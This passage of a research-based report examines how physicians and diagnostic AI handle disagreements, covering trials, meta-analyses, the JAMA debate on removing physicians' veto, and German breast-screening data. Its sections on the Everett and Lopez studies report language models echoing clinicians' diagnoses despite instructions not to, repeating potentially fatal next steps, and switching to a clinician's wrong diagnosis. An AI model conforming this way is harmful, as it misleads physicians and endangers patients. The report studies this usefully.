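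A physician who sees the system's answer first may anchor on it, adjusting too little from that starting point. A language model that receives the physician's diagnosis along with the case may repeat it as though it came from a separate analysis. Neither problem arises in the head CT case, because the detector receives only the scan and the radiologist had finished reading before the flag appeared.

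A model's agreement is less informative when the model echoes the physician. Suppose a physician is 70% sure of a diagnosis. A model that hasn't seen the diagnosis ranks the same disease first in 60% of cases where the physician is right and 10% where the physician is wrong. Its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 6, which raises the probability that the physician is right from 70% to 93%. Now suppose the physician mentions the diagnosis, and the model then ranks it first in 90% of cases where it is right and 75% where it is wrong. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.2, so the physician should end up only 74% sure, even if the model's answer looks the same.

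### A trial of both orders

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders of answering with a customised version of GPT-4. Their 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour for up to six written cases. Twenty-seven physicians pasted in the case and read the model's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. The other 43 first answered using ordinary references such as PubMed and Google, then pasted in their answers along with the case, and could revise them after reading the output. Both groups could also see a comparison of the two sets of answers, with a critique of each diagnosis.

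Physicians scored 85% on average when the AI went first and 82% when they went first. Those who went first had scored 75% on their initial answers, written without AI. The 3-point difference between 85% and 82% was not significant. Its plausible range runs from 1.7 points in favour of the physician going first to 7.6 points in favour of the AI going first. The trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points, so one order may still be several points better. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, with a plausible range of 1.1 to 16 points. That result is suggestive, but it is one of several comparisons in a trial that Everett and colleagues call exploratory.

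Answering after the model may well have helped these physicians. The model alone averaged 87%, well above their average without it, and anchoring on a source that is usually better than oneself raises the average score. Anchoring would do harm wherever the model was wrong, but the trial did not plant errors to measure that harm.

Echoing may also have limited how much the model helped physicians who answered first. Everett and colleagues examined 58 exchanges, 29 from each group. The physicians listed three diagnoses per case and the model listed five. When the model had seen the physician's list, its own included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it had not. Its next steps included all of the physician's in 52% of cases, compared with 24%. This happened even though the model was instructed to disregard the physician's answers. Physicians who answered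 first therefore often got back their own three diagnoses plus two more, which is less useful than five diagnoses from a separate analysis.

The physicians who answered first also showed the model their answers, so the two groups differed in two ways. A physician can instead write down a diagnosis and then paste in only the case, as some participants did by mistake. The trial can't show how well that works, since only six participants deviated from the instructions in any way.

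### How language models respond to a physician's view

The 58 exchanges are a small sample, and different physicians wrote the lists in the two groups. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, avoided the second problem by running GPT-4o on the trial's cases with and without the physicians' lists. The output shared at least three diagnoses with the physician's list in 8% of runs without the list and 79% of runs with it. The lists were the same in both conditions, so the increase came from showing them to the model.

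Their main experiment used 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each published with a discussion by experts. They tested eight language models, several of them at different settings for how much the model reasons before answering, for a total of 21 versions. Each version worked on every case 20 times under each of three conditions: with the case alone, with an expert's list of diagnoses and next steps, and with a flawed list. To make the flawed list, the researchers deleted the correct diagnosis and replaced the next steps with ones that an inexperienced clinician might suggest, many of them harmful. The prompt again asked for an independent analysis.

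The expert's list raised the share of runs that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Some of that gain is copying, since the correct diagnosis was on the list. The flawed list lowered the share by an average of 5.4 points, with a drop of 29.8 points for GPT-4o and none for Gemini 3 Pro at its high setting. The flawed list left out the correct diagnosis but didn't argue against it, so a model can drop a disease just because the physician hasn't thought of it, which is when the physician most needs to see it.

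The models also repeated harmful next steps, which clinicians had rated by how badly each could hurt the patient. Of the steps that could be fatal, GPT-4o repeated 78% at least once in its 20 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro at its high setting repeated 11%.

Lopez and colleagues then tested how the models responded to open disagreement. They asked each model to choose a final diagnosis from its list and replied with a clinician's argument for a different one. The argument was for the correct diagnosis if the model had chosen wrongly, and for a plausible wrong one if it had chosen correctly. The table shows how often six of the versions switched.

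| Model | Switched when the clinician was right | Switched when the clinician was wrong | Likelihood ratio of a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 100% | 99.6% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97.0% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 80B, standard | 93.5% | 74.6% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% | 4.2 |
| Qwen3 80B with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% | 1.8 |

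The likelihood ratios assume that either the physician or the model is right. If GPT-4o switches to the physician's diagnosis, that is no evidence that the physician is right. If GPT-5 with reasoning switches, the physician's odds of being right should rise about fourfold. But it rarely switches, and it kept its wrong diagnosis in about 74% of the cases where the clinician argued for the right one.

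A physician should be equally careful in interpreting a model's refusal to switch answers. GPT-5 without reasoning kept its answer in 54% of cases where the clinician was wrong and only 14% where the clinician was right, so its refusal multiplies the odds that the physician is wrong by about 4. With reasoning, the shares were 94% and 74%, so a refusal multiplies those odds by only about 1.3. A physician who doesn't know how a particular model responds to disagreement has no good way to interpret whether it switches or refuses.

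The way the physician argues also matters, but its effect differs between models. When the physician gave reasons for the wrong diagnosis, GPT-5 run without reasoning switched to it more often, in 46% of cases instead of 17%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched less often, in 43% instead of 74%. Almost all the versions resisted implausible diagnoses better than plausible ones. The researchers wrote the arguments, which were short and polished, and a tired physician's messages might have less effect. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently, so the percentages are best read as a sign of how widely models vary.

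For GPT-5 without reasoning, the flawed list had lowered the share of runs with the correct diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%. Putting a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" before the list eliminated that drop and kept the benefit of a good list. It did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous next steps. A physician would also have to add the statement even when feeling sure, because confident mistakes most need correcting.

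### Answering first when the system is failing

In a 2026 review in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, W. Michael Brode advises physicians to form their own assessment before consulting AI and asks developers to build that step into their software, according to Bihorac. An AI tool helped expert radiologists find swelling and tiny bleeds on the brain scans of patients with Alzheimer's disease, but it often flagged harmless blurs. A team at Duke University concluded that radiologists should read each scan carefully first and use the tool as a second opinion, according to an essay in *Time*.

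There is some evidence that the order affects how readily physicians defer to an AI. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment by Orson Xu and colleagues, published in August 2026, in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool. Physicians who saw the AI's answer first deferred to it more, especially when it came with a written explanation. Deferring more is harmful only when the AI is less likely to be right than the physician, so this finding doesn't by itself show that physicians diagnose better when they answer first.

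*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tested the advice under conditions where it should help. The 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. In fact, it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the next ten and none of the last ten. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The others recorded an answer first and could change it after seeing the AI's.

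Recording an answer first did not improve accuracy overall. Accuracy across both groups fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, participants who had answered first scored 52%, compared with 65% for the others. With 24 people in each group, that gap may be partly due to chance, but it gives no evidence that answering first protected accuracy.

The participants who answered first kept their skill, as their unaided answers were about as accurate in the last block as in the first. They recorded the right answer and then abandoned it. Their confidence in their own judgement also fell faster than their trust in the AI. They had heard that the AI was 96% accurate, so they may have taken each disagreement as a sign that they were getting worse. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had deteriorated, and only 18 said they had noticed changes when asked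 directly.

This is a serious problem for Brode's advice if it is meant to catch the system's errors. But the experiment was an extreme test. A real product is unlikely to go from 90% to zero within 40 cases, and the participants had no patient to examine and little information beyond the recording. Schlicker and colleagues also point out that answering first may help physicians keep their diagnostic skills, which a single session can't measure.

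Recording physicians' first answers can also help a hospital detect that the AI is getting worse, even if no physician notices or resists its errors. Suppose physicians are right about 75% of heart sounds and their errors are independent of the AI's. They will disagree with the AI in 30% of cases if it is 90% accurate, and in 75% if it is always wrong. The hospital could see this rise in its records, but not if physicians see the AI's answer first, because their answers will tend to follow the AI's as it gets worse.

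### Protocols for settling a disagreement

Marwaha and colleagues argue that an accurate algorithm helps only if it changes physicians' minds when they are wrong. They call structured interaction protocols a promising approach. Such a protocol can set out who answers first, who sees whose answer and what happens if the answers differ. Other researchers have tested a few of the many possible designs. Everett and colleagues' trial included a side-by-side comparison with critiques, and Schlicker and colleagues tested a compulsory first answer.

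In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a protocol that resembles Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement. A person and an AI answer separately. If they agree, that answer stands, and if they don't, a second person who has seen neither answer breaks the tie. Berger and colleagues used 10 existing datasets, with over 41,000 decisions, to work out what the protocol would have produced, by pairing people who had answered the same cases without AI. Four of the datasets were medical, two on skin lesions and two on lesions seen during colonoscopy. The others covered tasks such as spotting fake videos.

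The protocol did better than giving people the AI's advice in all 10 sets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, because of how people handled disagreements. When the AI was right and contradicted them, people who received its advice switched to its answer in only 34% of cases, while the tie-breaker independently chose that answer in 71%. *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) reports similar reluctance among five junior specialists who diagnosed hormone disorders and then reviewed a language model's output. When their first diagnosis was wrong and differed from the model's, they corrected it in 35% to 47% of cases. The model's own first choice was right in only 57% of cases overall, so it could not have helped them correct some of those errors.

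The tie-breaker was worse at rejecting bad advice. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, people who received advice kept their answer in 80% of cases, but the tie-breaker sided with the first person in only 47%. People tend to get the same cases wrong as an AI does. The protocol was still more accurate overall because the AI was right more often than the first person when they disagreed. On average, out of 100 cases, only the AI was right in 21 and only the first person in 13. At these rates, the tie-breaker settles about 21 of the 34 disagreements correctly, and a person with advice settles about 17 or 18 correctly.

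Always deferring to the AI would also settle 21 correctly. On these averages, the second person adds nothing to the AI's accuracy, although the protocol did beat the AI alone in some of the sets. At the same rates, the protocol does better than ordinary advice only if the AI is right in at least about 47% of the disagreements. Aidoc's contradicting flags in Stockholm were right at most 49% of the time, barely above that level. The rates will be different for radiologists looking for bleeds, so a hospital would need its own figures before adopting the protocol for a detector.

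It also takes staff, because the second person had to answer in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. When that person was weak, the results were worse than with ordinary advice. Berger and colleagues suggest giving the role to senior physicians. A hospital that does so should decide when the two physicians may talk. Kempt and Nagel want them to exchange reasons, but a colleague who has already heard both answers is no longer independent. The hospital can get both an independent reading and a discussion by asking for the colleague's reading first.

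*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* also considers settling a conflict by letting an algorithm decide or by sharing the decision with the patient. An algorithm would be quick and consistent but might overlook the circumstances of the case. None of the experiments described here tested either method on a disagreement between physician and AI.

### What a physician can do at the desk

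A physician working alone with a chatbot can still keep their answer separate from the chatbot's by writing down a diagnosis and a rough probability before opening it. The evidence that this improves accuracy is poor, but without a starting estimate the physician has nothing to update when they see the model's answer, and no record of how often they were right when the two disagreed.

The next step is to give the model the case without the diagnosis. Lopez and colleagues recommend this order for models that readily conform to the user. The physician enters all the relevant findings, including those that only the physician knows, but leaves out phrases such as "probable myasthenia" that reveal the suspected diagnosis. If the tool reads the patient's record itself, it may find the diagnosis in the physician's notes, and its agreement then deserves much less weight. Everett and colleagues had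 participants start a new conversation for each case, which also makes sense for a physician who has already typed in a suspicion.

If the answers differ, the physician can ask for the findings that support and contradict each diagnosis, without saying which one is theirs. This is better than asking whether the model is sure or whether it agrees on reflection, because the physician can check the findings. Most of the evidence for asking this question concerns what physicians find helpful. *CHORAL* (2026) tested a system in which several language-model agents assess a patient's health data and another combines their assessments. Clinicians found it easier to spot alternative interpretations and challenge the system's judgement than with a single agent, and they valued seeing the evidence behind the agents' disagreements. These ratings don't show that the clinicians' judgements became more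 accurate.

Some physicians dislike getting conflicting options from an AI. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), 158 participants commented on the AI's advice. Six described confusion or discomfort at conflicting options. Seven wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient, and most of those seven had received a single recommendation. These comments are too few to show which format is better, but they are a reason to keep the question narrow and ask about two diagnoses rather than ten.

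## Pooled studies of physicians, AI and the two together

Each of these experiments tested one or a few systems on one group of people. By pooling many experiments, researchers can examine more broadly whether physicians who see a system's output before deciding do better than the system alone. In 2026 this question became central to a public dispute about whether physicians should be able to overrule AI at all.

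### Comparing three arms

An experiment can answer this question only if it tests people alone, the AI alone, and people working with the AI. Many experiments don't test the AI alone. In *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Mark Steyvers and Aakriti Kumar point out that doing better than an unaided person is a weak test of the pair when the AI is more accurate than the person, because the person could pass it by copying all the AI's answers.

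The comparison with the AI alone shows how well people handle disagreements. Whenever a physician accepts the system's answer, the pair is right exactly when the system is. Their scores can differ only where the physician overrides:

pair's right answers − AI's right answers = correct overrides − mistaken overrides

If physicians working with an AI do worse than the AI alone, they are overriding it wrongly more often than rightly. The dermatologists who worked with CORA gave 36 fewer correct answers than it did, because they overrode it correctly 31 times and wrongly 67 times.

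The equation holds only if the pair and the AI are tested on the same cases and every answer is either right or wrong. Many of the pooled experiments used other measures, such as writing quality, and a low score for the pair on those measures is weaker evidence about overriding the AI.

### People with AI against the better of the two

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 three-arm experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They converted each result to Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

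| Comparison | Average g | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI advice helped people, but on average the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. The last two rows are more useful to a physician than that average. The pair outperformed both when people were better than the AI. When the AI was better, people who made the final decision lost part of its advantage but still did much better than they would have without it.

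Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same screen layout for several tasks and an AI that was 73% accurate on each. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to follow the AI every time. They identified birds 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which is more than either achieved alone.

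Overriding the AI at random would have given a score between 73% and 81%, so it can't explain the 90%. If the errors were independent, at least one of the two, the person or the AI, was right about 95% of the birds, so people chose the right answer in nearly every case where it was available. For the hotel reviews, the same calculation gives a ceiling of about 88%, and people scored far below it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If that carries over to medicine, the physicians who most need a system's corrections will be the worst at recognising them.

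The baseline puts the pair at a slight disadvantage, because the higher of two imprecise scores tends to be a little too high by chance. This could explain a small loss in experiments where people and AI were about equally good, but hardly a loss of half a standard deviation. Variation between experiments is a bigger problem, because it makes the average a poor forecast for any one hospital. The experiments ranged from physicians reading scans to online workers judging reviews, and real differences between them accounted for 97.7% of the spread in the results.

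The experiments also predate most research on language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. By late October they had 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35, with a plausible range of −0.52 to −0.18). Only 171 of the 1,955 results could be used for the second comparison, because the rest came from experiments that never scored the AI by itself. People checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage, so individual entries may be wrong, but many errors in the same direction would be needed to reproduce the earlier pattern.

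Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* that these averages underrate what people could do with practice. They reexamined the 74 papers behind the 2024 figures. Participants typically made 30 decisions in one session and were never told which were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with this feedback. Compared with the better of the two working alone, the pair averaged +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it. When the AI also explained its answers, the averages were +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it.

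None of those experiments directly compared feedback with no feedback, so something else may have caused the better results. The more serious problem is that physicians rarely get such feedback, so an experiment without it may be closer to hospital practice than one with it.

### What the healthcare studies add

Liu and colleagues pooled 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (Qian, 2026) reports that they found AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that the two together outperformed each alone less often than expected. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that the teams did not outperform the AI alone. This result is milder than the loss found in the broader meta-analysis. If the team performs only as well as the AI, physicians' correct and mistaken overrides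 roughly cancel out, so on average overriding does no measurable good or harm.

Liu and colleagues also found that simultaneous review, in which clinicians weigh the AI's output alongside their own assessment, worked better than a sequential hand-off. This is weak evidence against the advice to answer first, because a review of this kind mostly compares different studies, and those that used simultaneous review may also have had better software or easier cases. Everett and colleagues' trial compared the two orders directly and found a gap in the same direction, but it was too small to rule out chance.

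In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) report a much more favorable figure, classing 121 of the 140 studies they reviewed (86%) as positive. They warn that this is not an estimate of how well the teams work. A study could count as positive for greater accuracy, but also for saving time or because clinicians liked the product. Of the 88 studies about diagnosis, 67 compared clinicians with and without AI, and only 36 of those also reported how the AI did alone. Most of the positive results therefore show that AI helps physicians, as the meta-analyses also found, but not whether physicians improve on what the AI does alone.

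In research by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, combining the separate judgements of several people and several AIs produced the most accurate diagnoses. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* attributes this to people and machines making different errors. So even physicians who are less accurate than the AI may have information it lacks, and some of that information is lost when one physician reads the AI's answer and decides alone.

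### The argument for removing the physician's veto

Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla draw a more drastic conclusion in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, the August 2026 *JAMA* opinion piece. They argue that language models already match or beat physicians at five tasks: getting information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines and managing chronic disease. They expect that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, physicians who step in to correct it will make care worse. They think that by 2030 AI will probably be ready to do some of this work on its own.

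The gaps they cite, as reported in Medical Economics, are large. OpenAI's o3 put the correct final diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. Working through 56 difficult cases with a simulated budget of $8,000, Microsoft's MAI-DxO found the diagnosis about four times as often as physicians did, at 19.1% lower cost per case. Physicians judged that Google's AMIE took a good medical history in 85% of 159 simulated consultations, compared with 50% for human physicians.

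These comparisons probably exaggerate the difference in ordinary practice. The physicians who competed with MAI-DxO had no colleagues, textbooks or internet, and difficult cases favour whoever has read the most case reports. A trial with real patients is more persuasive. People with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 for those whose physicians adjusted it. But adjusting a dose using regular blood sugar readings is an unusually well-defined task, and a wrong adjustment shows up in the next reading.

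None of this shows that physicians would make the AI's results worse. The article bases that claim on the meta-analyses and on algorithm aversion, which it says about 75% of studies on the subject have found, most strongly among highly trained experts. It also predicts that physicians will lose skill as they come to depend on AI. Chess offers a precedent, since by 2017 programs playing alone had overtaken even the best teams of people and programs.

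Emanuel says in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, an interview with Southwick (2026), that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, a physician who corrects it is more likely to add an error than remove one. Physicians have to be more selective about overriding a system as it becomes more accurate. Suppose a physician notices and corrects half of a system's errors. If the system is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, the physician corrects 50 errors and can reject up to 50 of the 900 right answers, or one in 18, before adding more errors than they remove. If the system is right in 990 cases, the physician corrects only 5 errors and can reject at most 5 right answers, or one in 198.

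This reasoning is sound, but it gives every error the same weight and relies on accuracy across all cases, not just those where the system contradicts the physician. In Stockholm, a radiologist who rejected every Aidoc flag that contradicted a normal reading would have been right slightly more often than wrong, but would have missed 17 bleeds.

Two of the four authors stand to gain if the prediction comes true. Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist, invested early in OpenAI and has a stake in Curai Health, an online primary care company. His son Neal Khosla is Curai's chief executive. The physician Anjana Sharma, in *Insights from Anjana Sharma, MD, MAS*, asks whether this is the strongest possible conflict of interest. The oncologist Vinay Prasad replies to such complaints that most *JAMA* essays come from people who profit from what they recommend, and he finds the article's central claim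 entirely plausible. The Khoslas' interests are a good reason to check which studies the article selects, but they don't weaken the meta-analyses, which other researchers carried out.

### Replies from physicians

John Whyte, chief executive of the AMA, told Owens that performing a diagnostic test isn't the same as practising medicine, which he called an art. The AMA published a framework that week listing responsibilities that will stay with physicians as their tasks change. Advisory Board's *AI and physicians* (2026) gives five, including preserving patients' trust, exercising judgement and overseeing the use of technology. This is a reasonable account of why patients will still want physicians, but it doesn't answer the narrower claim that physicians make diagnoses worse when they overrule a more accurate system.

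Whyte also objects to the evidence. He says some of the studies the article cites were only simulations and some contradict its conclusion, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026). The cardiologist Eric Topol likewise calls the claim "unproven" because the studies did not take place in real-world medicine. Emanuel concedes to Southwick that few of them did, and says such trials are hard to run because rules on regulation, liability and payment are lacking.

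Robert Wachter, whose book *A Giant Leap* predicts that care by AI alone will be medicine's "economy class", concedes more than the AMA does. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Emanuel and Baker-Butler quote Wachter (2026) as agreeing that AI will often outperform physicians when someone gives it a curated set of facts, and that physicians may sometimes get in the way. He objects that patients don't arrive with curated facts and usually don't know which details matter. He points to an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much less accurately when laypeople described the case than when it received the written version.

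Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that those laypeople were describing someone else's illness. One participant read that a patient had the worst headache of their life and told the AI about a "bad headache", a mistake Emanuel and Baker-Butler think a real patient wouldn't make. This criticism of the Oxford study is fair, but it also partly applies to their own best evidence on taking histories. AMIE's patients were actors, who also described illnesses they didn't have and may have done so more clearly than frightened or confused patients would.

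They have a stronger reply in a study by Zeltzer and colleagues of 461 real visits. An AI questioned each patient in an online chat and recommended treatment. The physician, who had access to that recommendation, then saw the patient and made another. The physicians' recommendations were worse on average. The AI gathered the facts itself, so Wachter's objection doesn't apply. But physicians with access to the AI's recommendation didn't necessarily read and reject it, so the study may be weak evidence about deliberate overrides. It also compared only recommendations, and a better recommendation doesn't always lead to a healthier patient.

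In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji bases his reply on this last gap. Hospitals have learned from decades of work on quality of care that better scores on measurable steps don't always mean better results for patients. In a Kenyan trial, an AI assistant improved how clinicians recorded diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. Ranji wants trials that measure what happens to patients before AI alone replaces clinicians or the teams they form with it.

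Wachter also compares the physician to a doorman, whose other services become obvious only after an automatic door has replaced him. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone, whereas American physicians make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year. That figure indicates how much diagnosis could improve, but not how many of those errors an AI working alone would have avoided or how many new ones it would have made.

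### Why written cases may not carry over to patients

Written cases rarely give the physician any private information. A commenter on Prasad's essay points out that they also differ from practice because somebody has already checked that the facts are complete, consistent and true. A real record may contain a wrong diagnosis copied from note to note or, in the commenter's example, describe a patient as both pregnant and due for prostate cancer screening. Catching such errors is part of a physician's work, and an experiment that removes them beforehand doesn't measure how well the physician does it.

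This argument limits what we can conclude from the experiments, but it isn't evidence that physicians at the bedside override well. They may also repeat the errors in the record, and the facts they gather in person can mislead them. For example, a physician who sees a relaxed, talkative patient may dismiss a correct warning of a bleed. Only a study of real patients that records why physicians overrode the system, and whether they were right, could settle how much their extra information helps.

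In a reply to the *JAMA* article for Advisory Board, Jolene Ackerson describes her own experience as a physician assistant in a neurological intensive care unit. More than once, she writes, a patient's scans and scores showed no change but something seemed wrong to her. She acted on the feeling, and says the outcome would have been different if she hadn't. She may well have noticed something that nobody had recorded, but people tend to remember the hunches that came true and forget the others.

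### The physician as the last safeguard

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2026) starts from the same weakness as the *JAMA* article but reaches a different conclusion. It describes an endocrinologist who judges a nodule on a thyroid ultrasound to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. If the endocrinologist defers and the tool is wrong, the patient goes through needless and possibly harmful procedures. Overriding the tool means writing a justification and reassuring the patient. If the tool then proves right, the patient comes to harm and the endocrinologist may be liable for the delay.

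Toro-Tobon and colleagues object to regulators' recommendation to keep a clinician in the loop because it makes clinicians the "final guarantors" of a product's safety and shifts responsibility from its developers to them. The recommendation works only if clinicians who are already short of time can care for patients and also reliably catch errors in software whose workings they can't inspect. The authors conclude that no one should count on the clinician as a failsafe.

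Emanuel and his co-authors worry about physicians who reject good advice, while Toro-Tobon and colleagues worry about physicians who fail to catch bad advice. The dermatologists who worked with CORA made both mistakes. Taking away the physician's veto would prevent physicians from rejecting good advice, but it would leave nobody to catch any of the system's errors.

How much that matters depends on whether the system keeps working. In Schlicker and colleagues' experiment with heart sounds, participants still classified 58% of the last ten recordings correctly, although the AI was wrong about all of them. They were poor safeguards, but they did better than the AI alone would have. A meta-analysis of systems that work properly leaves out this benefit of having a person check the AI when it fails.

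Toro-Tobon and colleagues' argument therefore supports keeping the veto without relying on it. If a physician catches only some errors, the developer and the hospital have to find the rest. The tool's record on nodules that specialists consider benign would give the endocrinologist evidence about this nodule, which a regulator's approval and a duty to review the output do not.

### What an average says about one disagreement

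People working with AI usually do worse than the AI alone. The averages support deferring to the system by default when it is clearly more accurate than the physician and both have the same facts. They don't support this when the physician is more accurate, as in the bird example. A specialist and a junior doctor who get the same output on the same patient may therefore have good reason to respond differently.

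Even where physicians and AI together do worse than the AI alone, some kinds of override may be worth keeping. In the earlier "broken leg" example, the physician overrode the system 120 times, was right 51 times and wrong 69 times, and so made 18 fewer correct diagnoses than the system alone. Twenty of those overrides were based on a decisive fact that the system lacked. If the physician had overridden it only in those 20 cases, there would have been 20 more correct diagnoses than with the system alone.

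A pooled score would show only the loss of 18. Vaccaro and colleagues couldn't separate the two kinds of override, because an overall accuracy figure doesn't record why anyone disagreed. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so their averages mainly describe people who could override for any reason. The averages don't show how physicians would do if they had to name the fact that the system lacked before overruling it.

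## What happened to patients when physicians and deployed systems disagreed

Hospitals that use diagnostic systems every day have records of real disagreements, in which the physician has met the patient and can order a test. But a hospital usually learns whether the physician or the system was right only if someone investigates the patient, and whether anyone does often depends on which of the two was followed.

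### Disagreements in German breast screening

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk et al., 2025) covers 461,818 women screened by 119 radiologists at 12 sites in Germany's breast screening programme. Two radiologists read each scan independently. If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. This process resembles Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement. For 260,739 of the women, at least one of the two radiologists used viewing software with an AI system called Vara.

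Vara could contradict a radiologist in two ways. It tagged 59% of these scans as normal, and radiologists could see the tag in the worklist before opening the scan. For the 1.5% it rated most suspicious, it showed a warning only after the radiologist had called the scan normal. The warning marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to accept or reject it.

| | Women | Recalled | Cancers found |
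|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist called the scan normal, then accepted a warning | 1,077 | 541 | 204 |
| Radiologist called the scan normal and rejected a warning | 1,156 | not known | not known |
| Vara tagged the scan normal, but it went to a conference | 8,032 | 1,905 | 20 |

Radiologists accepted 48% of Vara's 2,233 warnings, and 19% of the women whose warnings they accepted had cancer. Even if every rejected warning was false, at least 9% of all the warnings were correct, in a programme that finds cancer in about six women per 1,000. When scans that Vara had tagged as normal went to a conference, radiologists found one cancer in 402 women and recalled about 95 women for each cancer they found.

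These yields don't show that Vara is more accurate than the radiologists. Warnings appeared only on scans that Vara scored as highly suspicious, and normal tags only on scans in the lower part of its range, where cancer is rare no matter who reads them. Some of the 8,032 referrals also weren't deliberate overrides, because for more than half of the women in the AI group, one of the two radiologists didn't use the viewer and so couldn't see Vara's output.

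The table shows the effect of never contradicting the normal tags. Eisemann and colleagues modelled a programme in which nobody reads scans tagged normal. It would find 16.7% more cancers than screening without AI, with a 15% lower recall rate. Screening in the actual AI group found 17.6% more cancers, with a 2.5% lower recall rate. Leaving the normal-tagged scans in that group unread would have spared 1,905 women a recall and missed 20 cancers. Whether that is a good exchange depends on the action threshold.

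The figure of 204 cancers may also overstate what the warnings achieved. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, but the second reader might have caught some. Screening with Vara found about one more cancer per 1,000 women than screening without it, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 1.7. The 204 cancers amount to about 0.8 per 1,000, so the claim is plausible in size. The estimate of one extra cancer per 1,000 relies on a statistical correction, because radiologists chose when to use the viewer and some used it mainly for scans with a normal tag.

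Sixty-one of the 204 were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that haven't spread beyond the milk ducts and in some women never will. For those women a correct warning may have led to treatment they didn't need.

### The women whose warnings were dismissed

The 1,156 women whose warnings a radiologist rejected had no immediate tests unless the other radiologist raised a concern. Eisemann and colleagues followed women for at least 200 days, which is too short for most missed cancers to appear. They say they don't know whether the rejections were correct, and plan to look again after two to three years.

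Until then, only rough limits are possible. The radiologists dismissed about 219 cancers if cancer was as common among these women as among those whose warnings they accepted, and about seven if it was only as common as among all screened women. Relative AI reliance, the share of the system's correct contradictions that the physician accepts, was therefore between 48% and 97%. The radiologists presumably accepted the more convincing warnings, which would put the true figure above 48%. They seem to have considered the warnings, since they spent a median of 99 seconds on scans that Vara rated highly suspicious and 16 seconds on those it tagged as normal.

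Other prospective trials have mainly reported totals. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, one radiologist and an AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women, according to Eisemann and colleagues. Such totals don't show how often radiologists dismissed correct AI flags. To find out, researchers would have to follow the women whose flags were dismissed and report their cancers separately.

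### Cancers that appeared after a normal scan

Researchers can also start with interval cancers, which are diagnosed in women between screenings, after radiologists judged the earlier scan normal. If the AI marked the right spot on that scan, acting on the mark might have led to an earlier diagnosis.

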